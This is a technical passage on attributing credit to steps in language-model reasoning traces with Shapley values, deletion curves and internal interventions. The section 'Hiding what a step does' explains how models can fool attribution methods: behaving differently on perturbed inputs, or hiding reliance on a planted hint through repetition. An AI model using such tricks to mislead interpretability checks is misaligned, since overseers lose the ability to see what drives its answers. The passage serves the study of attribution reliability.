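The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, does solve it. We divide the steps into groups and average only over orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. Each group's total is then the Shapley value it would have as a single player. If the k copies form one group, step 1 arrives before all of them in half the orders and after all of them in the other half. Step 1 and the group therefore score 1/2 each, however many copies there are.

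This works only if we choose the right groups, as the pencil problem shows:

| Steps grouped together | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

An automatic method could easily group steps 1 and 2, since both are multiplications about pencils. Step 1 would then get even more credit than it does without groups, and step 3 would get none.

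The Owen value therefore requires us to know in advance which steps can replace each other, which is much of what we wanted to learn from the scores. It also requires each step to belong to only one group, but a step such as "168 − 135" repeats two earlier results. One way to find a step's replacements before grouping is to search for a second sufficient set that excludes that step, as described in the previous section.

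*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tests attribution under redundancy by giving each of three AI agents an identical clone and adding up the credit for each role. Leave-one-out scores had a rank correlation of 0 with the reference Shapley values, because a clone could always replace the missing agent. The paper's own method, which uses a single run to infer which agents' content supported the answer, reached 0.81.

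This test clones every role equally, so it can't reveal the credit that Shapley values lose through repetition. Each role is still equally likely to arrive first, so its total Shapley value is the same as without clones. Cloning only one agent would change the totals. In the earlier example of three identical answers worth 14 points, each role scores 14/3. If only one role had a clone, it would score 7 and the other two would score 3.5 each.

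For reasoning steps, the loss follows from the definition of the Shapley value. Nobody appears to have measured how large it is in real traces, but traces like the base-16 one, which repeats an entire conversion, have many steps where it could occur.

### What an average leaves out

Kumar and colleagues also question whether averaging marginal contributions produces an explanation at all. People who ask for an explanation usually care about some comparisons more than others and tend to prefer necessary causes.

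Kumar and colleagues give the example of a beetle that grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The temperature is necessary, but neither mutation is, because the other would be enough. They argue that the temperature is therefore the better explanation, and that dividing the outcome among all three causes conflicts with this.

The beetle example has the same structure as the pencil problem, with the temperature in the role of step 1. The Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 rank the temperature first. More generally, if the value is zero whenever a certain step is missing, and adding steps never lowers the value, no other step can score higher than that one. The objection is therefore stronger against the numbers than against the ranking, because a reader can't infer from a score of 2/3 that the answer always needs step 1.

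In another of their examples, a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so all the features get equal credit, even if one is far larger than the rest. Likewise, when an answer needs every step, a difficult calculation scores no higher than a copied figure. This is less of a problem for a capable model, which can usually do without an easy step by working it out itself.

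Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning*, compared Shapley values with simpler scores in practice. Three GPT-5 agents acted as medical specialists and discussed patients with rare diseases for up to three rounds. The researchers scored what each agent said, turned the top quarter of the remarks from 30 cases into written advice, and gave this advice to the agents in later cases. They tried three ways to assign credit:

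- Naive credit relies on a language model's rating of each remark.
- Difference rewards are leave-one-out scores for the agents in a round.
- Shapley-style credit estimates each agent's Shapley value from random orders.

The table shows how often the correct disease appeared in the agents' final list.

| Credit method | Ranked first | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 39% | 51% | 61% | 75% |
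| Difference rewards | 40% | 53% | 61% | 74% |
| Shapley-style | 35% | 49% | 59% | 75% |

Hu and colleagues explain that averaging dilutes the credit for decisive moves, while remarks that merely keep the discussion coherent earn steady credit in many coalitions. They also mention sampling noise, though they could have avoided the part that comes from sampling orders by averaging over all six possible orders of the three agents.

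The way they converted scores into shares may also have contributed. Each agent's share is proportional to e^(βq), where q is its score and β is the same constant for all methods. With β = 1 and the scores from the pencil problem, step 1 gets 58% of the credit from leave-one-out scores but only 45% from Shapley values, because the Shapley values are closer together. A larger β would have increased the differences between the Shapley shares.

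The experiment measured whether the advice helped in later cases, not whether each method had found the decisive remarks. The results are a reason to doubt Shapley values for selecting advice. They are only weak evidence for leave-one-out scores, because naive credit, which removes no agents, did almost as well as difference rewards. They apply to reasoning steps only by analogy, since the players were agents in a discussion.

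### Irrelevant steps can outrank relevant ones

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value, a relevant feature can have a value of zero, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misleading rankings occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables.

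In one example, a classifier outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), it outputs 0. Fixing x₁ and x₂ at their input values guarantees this output, so x₃ is irrelevant. The value of a coalition (a set of present features) is the average output over all settings of the absent features. This gives Shapley values of −1/4 for x₁, −3/8 for x₂ and 1/8 for x₃. Although x₃ is irrelevant, it gets credit because it affects the average whenever x₁ is absent.

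A small change to the pencil problem also produces a wrong ranking. Steps 1 and 2 are still the two multiplications, but step 3 is now "I think the answer is 33". Suppose the model always answers 33 when it has both multiplications. Without both, it answers 33 with probability 0.9 if it has step 3, and never if it doesn't. The Shapley values of steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Only steps 1 and 2 together guarantee the answer, so step 3 is irrelevant by the logical definition, yet it scores three times as much as either of the others.

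A different value function removes the conflict. If a coalition is worth 1 when it guarantees the answer and 0 when it doesn't, the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. In Huang and Marques-Silva's setting, this always gives irrelevant features a score of zero, because adding one never makes an insufficient set sufficient. It also gives every relevant feature a positive score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the misleading scores partly to sets of features that shouldn't count, which points toward this solution, but it concludes that the whole concept is "fundamentally flawed". For reasoning steps, the solution works only if a set that guarantees the answer still does so after more steps are added, and adding an uncorrected error can break that guarantee.

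Requiring a step to guarantee the answer is also too strict for a language model. If step 3 produced the answer every time instead of 90% of the time, it would be sufficient by itself and would become relevant, but its Shapley value would rise only from 0.6 to 0.67. With the threshold of 0.8 that Nikankin and colleagues used for their cores, step 3 already counts as sufficient. A score of 0.6 fairly describes a model that usually follows a stated answer, but it doesn't show where the model worked out that answer.

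The wrong ranking can arise when a coalition's value is a probability, a success rate or an average over replacements. If every coalition gives either a right or a wrong answer, and adding steps never turns a right answer wrong, irrelevant steps score zero. The proofs concern classifiers with binary inputs, and nobody seems to have checked how often the problem occurs in real traces.

### When scores do no better than guessing

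Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature's score shows how the model's output would change if that feature changed. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Complete means efficient, with v(∅) set to the average output on the baseline inputs. Linear means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would give it. SHAP's Shapley values have both properties.

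The theorem has two conditions:

1. We want to know the model's behaviour while the feature stays within a distance δ of its actual value. This interval lies inside a wider interval of possible values, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling in the wider interval but outside the narrower one.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. For each behaviour we want to tell apart, it includes every model that behaves this way inside the narrower interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this for simple behaviours.

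Suppose someone sees only the scores and must decide which of two behaviours the model has, such as an output that rises with the feature or one that falls. Specificity and sensitivity are the probabilities of correctly recognising the first and second behaviour respectively, each taken for the model where it is lowest. Under the theorem, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity for any two behaviours, a bound that a coin toss also reaches.

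The proof relies on the baseline being far from the actual input. We can leave the model's behaviour near the actual value unchanged and adjust its output farther away until the feature has any score we like. A feature can therefore have the same score in two models that behave in opposite ways near that value. Kumar and colleagues give a simple example, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the feature scores 2, but the output is already at its maximum, so increasing x would lower it.

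The worst case in a theorem might be rare in ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which are both complete and linear, performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

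Steps that are either present or absent don't meet the first condition. Let 1 mean present and 0 mean absent. If the interval around 1 excludes 0, it contains only the step as it is, so there is no change to predict. If it includes 0, the baseline always falls inside it. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their result to extend to discrete features with "more than a few distinct values", but a step has only two. For a trace with a single step, completeness even makes the score equal the effect of removing that step.

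With two or more steps, scores can still mislead about deletions. Suppose a model has to decide whether a charity may sublet its office, and its trace quotes two clauses of a lease that it can't otherwise see:

- Step A: Clause 7 forbids subletting.
- Step B: Clause 9 exempts charities from clause 7.

| Steps kept | Probability of the correct answer, "yes" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0.5 |
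| A and B | 1 |

Step A has a Shapley value of 0, and step B has a Shapley value of 0.5. Yet deleting step A from the full trace lowers the probability of the answer from 1 to 0.5. Step A lowers the probability when it is alone and raises it when step B is present, and the Shapley value averages these two effects to 0.

If adding a step never lowers the value, such cancellation is impossible, and a score of zero does mean that the step has no effect. Small positive scores remain ambiguous because a step's leave-one-out effect has so little weight in a long trace. In a 144-step trace, a step that scores 0.005 could have a leave-one-out effect anywhere between 0 and 0.72.

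The theorem is more relevant to questions about altered steps, since a number in a step can take many values. A deletion score depends on what the model does without the step, which may not show how it would respond if the number were off by one. In the earlier example about numbers divisible by 2 or 3, deleting the count of even numbers barely mattered, but altering it changed the answer. Extending the theorem to text would still require defining which edits count as small.

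Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then testing the model directly. For ten continuous features, one such test takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Testing the effect of deleting steps takes far fewer. An editor who wants to remove 40 particular sentences can run the model once without them, which is more reliable than any set of attribution scores.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. Similarly, two models reading the pencil trace could take the figure of 135 from different steps, so no strict ranking of steps 2 and 3 would be faithful to both. This limit matters when we compare models, but not when we audit a single answer from one model.

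### Hiding what a step does

Some models are built to mislead an attribution method. Kumar and colleagues report that in 2020 Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP creates. KernelSHAP's explanations then make the models look fair. Sarpong and Commey note that the attack also works against LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs, and recommend restricting the tests to realistic inputs.

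A reasoning model could use the same trick if it could detect when sentences are missing from a trace. Suppose it follows a planted hint when given the complete trace, but ignores the hint whenever any step is missing. The hidden behaviour then appears in only one coalition, the full trace. If that behaviour changes v(N) by c, additivity means every step's Shapley value changes by c/n. With 144 steps and c = 0.5, each score rises by about 0.003 and the ranking stays the same, so the scores don't reveal the hint's influence. Leave-one-out scores don't reveal it either, because they all rise by c.

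Nobody appears to have demonstrated this for reasoning traces, and it would probably take deliberate training. Methods that force an answer or regenerate the continuation would be harder to fool, because their text has no gaps.

Repeating a step is an easier way to hide it, because the model doesn't have to detect a test. Two copies of a fact can hide it from leave-one-out scores, and more copies can hide it from Shapley values if the answer also needs another step. Training that penalised high scores for certain kinds of statement could therefore teach a model to repeat those statements instead of relying on them less. Scoring all the copies as one group would remove that incentive if the grouping method recognised paraphrases.

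## Checking attributions against known answers and model internals

We can calculate a Shapley value correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model. To check the conclusion, we need evidence that didn't go into the score, such as results from other deletions, from a model trained so that we already know the right attribution, or from the model's internal states.

### What deletion curves reward

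Researchers most often check a ranking with a deletion curve, as Wei and colleagues did for AttriCoT. An insertion curve does the reverse, adding the top-ranked steps to an empty trace one at a time. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with images, subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. The table shows the same difference for three rankings of the steps in the pencil problem, using sums instead of areas.

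| Ranking | Value after removing one, two, three steps | Value after adding one, two, three steps | Insertion sum minus deletion sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The ranking 1, 2, 3 gets the best possible deletion curve because removing step 1 loses the answer immediately. The value then stays at 0, so the curve doesn't test steps 2 and 3. Leave-one-out scores of 1, 0 and 0 get this curve, and so do Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, although only the Shapley values give steps 2 and 3 any credit. The ranking 2, 3, 1 removes the two interchangeable steps together, which shows that they matter as a pair, but its deletion curve is rated worse.

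Adding the insertion curve separates the three rankings but still doesn't reveal redundancy. If step 3 were filler and the answer needed both steps 1 and 2, the ranking 1, 2, 3 would produce the same two curves, even though no other step could replace step 2.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, by Pedro Brom, gives a real example from a model that sorts short requests into categories. The model classified a Portuguese request for notifications about calendar events with a probability of 0.9999, and removing any single word did not change the decision. The area under the deletion curve was 0.998 out of 1, which means that the probability hardly fell as more words were removed. Brom concludes that the request contains redundant evidence, but the model may also have favoured this category regardless of the request's content. When Brom gave the same model an empty text, it made the same decision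 as for the full request in 42% of cases.

A more general problem is that the curve is usually computed by removing steps in the same way as the method that produced the scores. In the earlier question about numbers divisible by 2 or 3, deleting the steps produced the opposite ranking from altering their numbers, and each ranking passes when tested with the method that produced it.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem with images. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They also proved that this happens in linear models, where the best methods use both a feature's value and its weight if zeros replace the features, but only the weight if the experimenter adds random noise to the features instead.

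Insertion curves ranked the methods more consistently, but Picard and colleagues don't regard this as an advantage, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from images closer to it. Insertion curves probably have the same problem with reasoning traces, since they start with one or two isolated sentences, whereas deletion curves start with nearly complete text.

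Methods can also differ in how much information they remove, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the usual tests can unfairly penalise some methods as a result. It adjusts for the expected loss of information. In a reasoning trace, a ranking that puts long sentences first removes more text with each deletion, so plotting the curve against the number of tokens removed would be fairer.

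Deletion curves can still show which ranking lowers the score faster as steps are removed. Brom compared each ranking with every possible order of the same words. On a commercial model, removing words in Shapley order lowered the score faster than 94% to 96% of the orders on average, compared with 71% to 75% for leave-one-out. The model's probabilities had only two decimals, so most leave-one-out scores were exactly zero, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determined much of the leave-one-out ranking.

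### Predicting other deletions

Scores can also serve as predictions. To predict the loss from deleting several steps, we add up their scores. Infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a standard measure, is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes over a chosen set of deletions. For the pencil problem it gives:

| Deletions in the test | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
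|---|---|---|
| each single step | 0 | 0.06 |
| each pair of steps | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Leave-one-out scores predict single deletions perfectly because they are calculated from those deletions. Shapley values do better on pairs, but they predict a loss of only 1/3 from deleting both steps 2 and 3, when the actual loss is 1. Which method predicts better therefore depends on the deletions tested. A fair test uses deletions that resemble those in the intended use and were not used to calculate the scores.

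We can test whether interactions matter by fitting one equation with only single-step terms and another that adds pair terms, then comparing their predictions for new deletions. Suppose the pencil trace also contains many filler steps and we have enough random deletions to estimate the coefficients exactly. The table gives the share of the variation in v that each equation explains.

| Chance of keeping each step | Single steps only | With pairs | With pairs and triples |
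|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 93% | 100% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% | 100% |

The equation without pairs appears very accurate when most steps stay in the trace, but if we keep step 1 and remove steps 2 and 3, it predicts 0.83 when the true value is 0. The equation with pairs predicts 0.08. Such deletions make up less than 1% of the sample, so the error barely affects the overall accuracy figure. It would be better to report accuracy separately for deletions that remove several similar steps together.

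Butler and Agarwal tested ProxySPEX on 1,000 deletions per input that they hadn't used for fitting. As they fitted on more deletions, equations without interactions stopped improving, while ProxySPEX kept improving.

They also used each fitted function to choose the set of units whose removal should change the output most, then removed that set from the real input. Sets chosen by functions that included interactions generally changed the output more than sets chosen by functions without them. This test is better suited to redundancy than a deletion curve because it chooses a whole set for each size. A method that identifies two steps as copies can remove both, even if neither would rank highly alone.

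Accurate predictions for random deletions don't guarantee accurate scores for single steps. In one of Brom's experiments, an equation with pair terms produced ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time. They contained it 92% and 89% of the time for new random combinations of words in the two languages tested, but only 49% and 59% of the time for the effect of deleting one word from the full text. Random combinations usually lack about half of the words, so they may provide little information about the text with only one word missing.

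### Evidence planted during training

In most experiments, nobody knows the correct attribution. Brom created a known answer by planting five invented words in a classifier's training data. One word determined a category alone, two were interchangeable, and two worked only together. The classifier learned all three rules with at least 96.8% accuracy.

But learning a rule didn't always produce the intended interaction. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the interchangeable words had the expected negative interaction in every test case. The word that worked alone showed the expected pattern in only 35% to 38% of cases, and the words that worked together in only 3% to 6%. Each of the words meant to work together raised the log-odds by about 2.4 on its own. Brom therefore used only the interchangeable words as a known answer, so the results don't show whether any method can detect synergy.

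The methods had to label evidence as unique, redundant, synergistic or none of these. All but one method used probabilities rounded to two decimals, to imitate a commercial model that returns nothing more precise.

| Method | Probabilities | F1 score, averaged over the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Shapley interaction index | rounded | 0.901 |
| HEDGE, a hierarchical explanation method | rounded | 0.889 |
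| Leave-one-out effect compared with the effect in an empty text | rounded | 0.773 |
| Möbius coefficients | exact | 0.632 |
| Bayesian equation with pair terms | rounded | 0.300 |

The Möbius coefficients did much worse than the Shapley interaction index, even though they were computed from exact data. The coefficients depend only on texts with at most two units, whereas the index averages over many contexts, which probably made it more reliable.

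Rounding may explain the Bayesian equation's low score. A reading of 1.00 could mean 0.995 or 0.999999, so the log-odds could be any number above 5.3. The Bayesian equation accounts for this uncertainty. Computing an interaction index requires a single number for each reading, and the table shows the results of using 5.3 for every 1.00.

| Two words | Log-odds with neither, one, both | Rounded probabilities | True interaction | Interaction from rounded values |
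|---|---|---|---|---|
| can replace each other | −2, 8, 8 | 0.12, 1.00, 1.00 | −10 | −7.3 |
| act independently | −2, 6, 14 | 0.12, 1.00, 1.00 | 0 | −7.3 |
| work together | −2, 0, 8 | 0.12, 0.50, 1.00 | 6 | 3.3 |

Interchangeable words and strong independent words produce identical rounded readings. A method that accounts for the uncertainty can't distinguish them, while the index reports redundancy for both. Because redundancy is always the correct answer in this test, the index's score of 0.901 may overstate how well it separates different kinds of evidence. Brom suggests that the Bayesian equation failed because its estimates were too uncertain, but didn't test this. Running the index on exact probabilities would show how much rounding affected its score.

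### Relevant sentences in a story

*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (Berghaus, Zela and colleagues, 2026) used stories whose logic determines which sentences are relevant. Each sentence gives the position of one object relative to another, and the question is how two of the objects are related. A sentence is relevant if it is part of the chain connecting those two objects.

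For 243 stories, Berghaus and colleagues deleted every possible set of sentences and calculated each sentence's exact Shapley value for the log-probability of the correct answer. The probability that a randomly chosen relevant sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one (the AUROC) was 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The same calculation for a separate controller, which decides how many times the model should process the story, gave an AUROC of 0.46. Other tests had already shown that the controller responds to the length of the story but hardly to that of the chain. The comparison shows that the Shapley calculation doesn't automatically favour relevant sentences.

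The AUROC can be below 1 even when the scores are correct, because the model may sometimes rely on an irrelevant sentence, and a correct attribution gives that sentence credit. We can work out from the story's logic what a good model should use, but the words that Brom planted are better evidence of what a particular model does use.

The Shapley values also suggested a weakness in the model, because irrelevant sentences that mentioned an object from the question tended to lower the probability of the correct answer. To test whether the name caused this, Berghaus and colleagues changed one letter so that an irrelevant sentence mentioned a different object. Sentences that mentioned an object from the question were no more harmful than those that mentioned another object on the chain. They suggest that the negative scores came mainly from deletions that broke the chain and left the irrelevant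 sentence as a false route. Although the scores were exact, they gave a misleading impression of how the model handles complete stories.

### What a test on reasoning traces would need

Both studies score text that the model received as input. In a comparable test on reasoning traces, the model would have to write the evidence itself, and the experimenters would still need to know how the answer depends on it. No published study appears to have run such a test for interactions between steps.

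Researchers could train a model to start each trace with a few invented words, chosen at random, and then to answer according to one of Brom's three rules. The answer would depend on words that hadn't been sampled when the question was asked, so the model's accuracy from the question alone should be no better than chance.

The researchers would then have to test every combination of the planted steps to check that the model had learned the intended interactions. They would need exact probabilities, and versions in which the model repeats the evidence in different words, since real traces often contain paraphrases. The distance between planted steps should also vary, with enough filler between them to make the search realistic.

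This would show whether a method can recover dependence on text, but copying an invented word is much simpler than doing a calculation. A harder test could use arithmetic problems with planted repetitions. Halder and colleagues' generator, which changes the numbers but keeps the order of the steps, could produce many traces with the same known structure.

### Where the model did the work

Even a method that passed such a test would only show what the answer depends on. Insertion and deletion curves have the same limit. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that neither curve constrains the hidden computation that produces the output.

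Suppose a model that can redo 45 × 3 reads the pencil trace, and we change 135 to 125 in step 2, step 3, or both. Its answer depends on how it gets the figure.

| Source of the figure | Step 2 altered | Step 3 altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model copies it from step 3 | 33 | 43 | 43 |
| the model notices the mismatch and uses the correct copy | 33 | 33 | 43 |
| the model recalculates it | 33 | 33 | 33 |

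If two steps contain the same result and we alter only one, we can't tell whether the model uses the other copy or recalculates the result. We have to alter both together, just as we have to delete both to detect redundancy.

Altering both still doesn't show where the model first worked out 135. It may have done the multiplication internally before writing step 2, in which case step 2 only records the result. An answer of 33 also doesn't show that the model ignored the text in the original run, because the obvious error in "45 × 3 = 125" may have prompted it to recalculate.

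Models do seem to make such corrections. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that a model's internal record of intermediate results can stay correct even when the written steps are noisy or incomplete. It also cites studies in which models followed several lines of reasoning in parallel, so a single path through the written steps may describe only part of the computation.

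Researchers can test a model's internal states by copying them from one run into another and seeing whether the output changes, a method called activation patching. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copied states from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. The output moved toward what the model produced with reasoning, so those states contain information the model can use for its answer. But the state at a late step also reflects all the text before it, so this result doesn't identify which step contributed the information.

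Internal tests don't always identify particular positions as important. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) measured how much the answer depended on the internal state at each token and layer. In models trained with written reasoning, it found no clear link between particular tokens and the answer for comparison and sorting tasks, but a strong link for a task that required combining two facts in sequence. The lack of a clear link in the first two tasks may mean that the written reasoning had little effect, or that several positions held the same information, since testing one position at a time can miss redundancy inside a model too.

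Agreement between text scores and internal states can also be hard to interpret. Nikankin and colleagues' probes predicted which steps would stay in a sufficient core. They also found that one model's internal states could predict the important steps for another model, and concluded that models represent importance in similar ways. But a different model reading the same text has much of the same information, so a probe can succeed without revealing the computation of the model that wrote the trace.

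The stories of Berghaus and colleagues allow a more direct comparison. Their model passes its internal states through a block of layers up to four times, and the researchers restricted these updates to certain sentences. Updating only the sentences on the chain worked about as well as updating the whole story, while updating only the irrelevant sentences barely helped, a difference of 26 to 32 points in accuracy. Adding noise to the states at the chain sentences roughly halved accuracy, but the same noise at irrelevant sentences had little effect.

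Here the text deletions and the internal interventions both point to the chain as the part that matters. Their agreement is better evidence than either result alone, but it comes from one training run of one model on simple generated stories. The model also read the sentences rather than writing them, so the agreement doesn't show where a model computes its answer when it generates a trace.

### Backup components in GPT-2

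Removing part of a model can change how the rest of it works. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attention heads that help the model produce the right name and eight backup heads that take over if those three fail.

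The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred the right name by subtracting the wrong name's score from the right name's, before conversion to probabilities. The difference was 2.57 in the intact model. They then removed heads individually and together.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from single removals | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
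| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. For random sets of the same size, the two were about equal. If we treat the primary heads as one player and the backups as another, their discrete derivative is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72, which indicates redundancy.

After the researchers removed the primary heads, the backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. A small drop in the margin after a component is removed therefore doesn't mean that the component did little in the original run.

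The same applies to reasoning steps. If we delete step 2 and the model recalculates 135, the score reflects a computation that the deletion caused.

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always identify a backup. A completely inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and zero effect on removal as an irrelevant component. The two differ only after the primary component is removed. The researchers' method, CoAx, therefore measures each component's effect with the primary heads present and with them removed, and ranks components by the increase. CoAx scored 0.941 on an AUROC-type measure of finding the eight known backups, compared with 0.603 for removing heads one at a time from the intact model.

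In the pencil problem, deleting step 3 has no effect while step 2 is present but loses the answer once step 2 is gone, so the increase is 1. Deleting step 1 loses the answer in both cases, so the increase is 0. The comparison therefore correctly identifies step 3 as the replacement for step 2. In a trace of 144 steps, finding the replacements for one chosen step requires computing at most 288 values.

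The result depends on what we remove first. If a trace states a fact three times, removing one copy doesn't reveal the other two, because either can still supply the fact without the other. If we remove too much, such as steps 1 and 2 together, the answer is already gone, so deleting step 3 has no further effect. Gong and colleagues also needed to know the primary heads in advance. When they started with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score for finding the backups fell to about 0.40, worse than chance.

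An internal version of this test would leave the trace intact and replace the model's states at steps 2 and 3, separately and together. Nikankin and colleagues replaced states at single steps, but nobody appears to have compared the effects of replacing states at pairs of steps with the interaction scores from deleting the same pairs.
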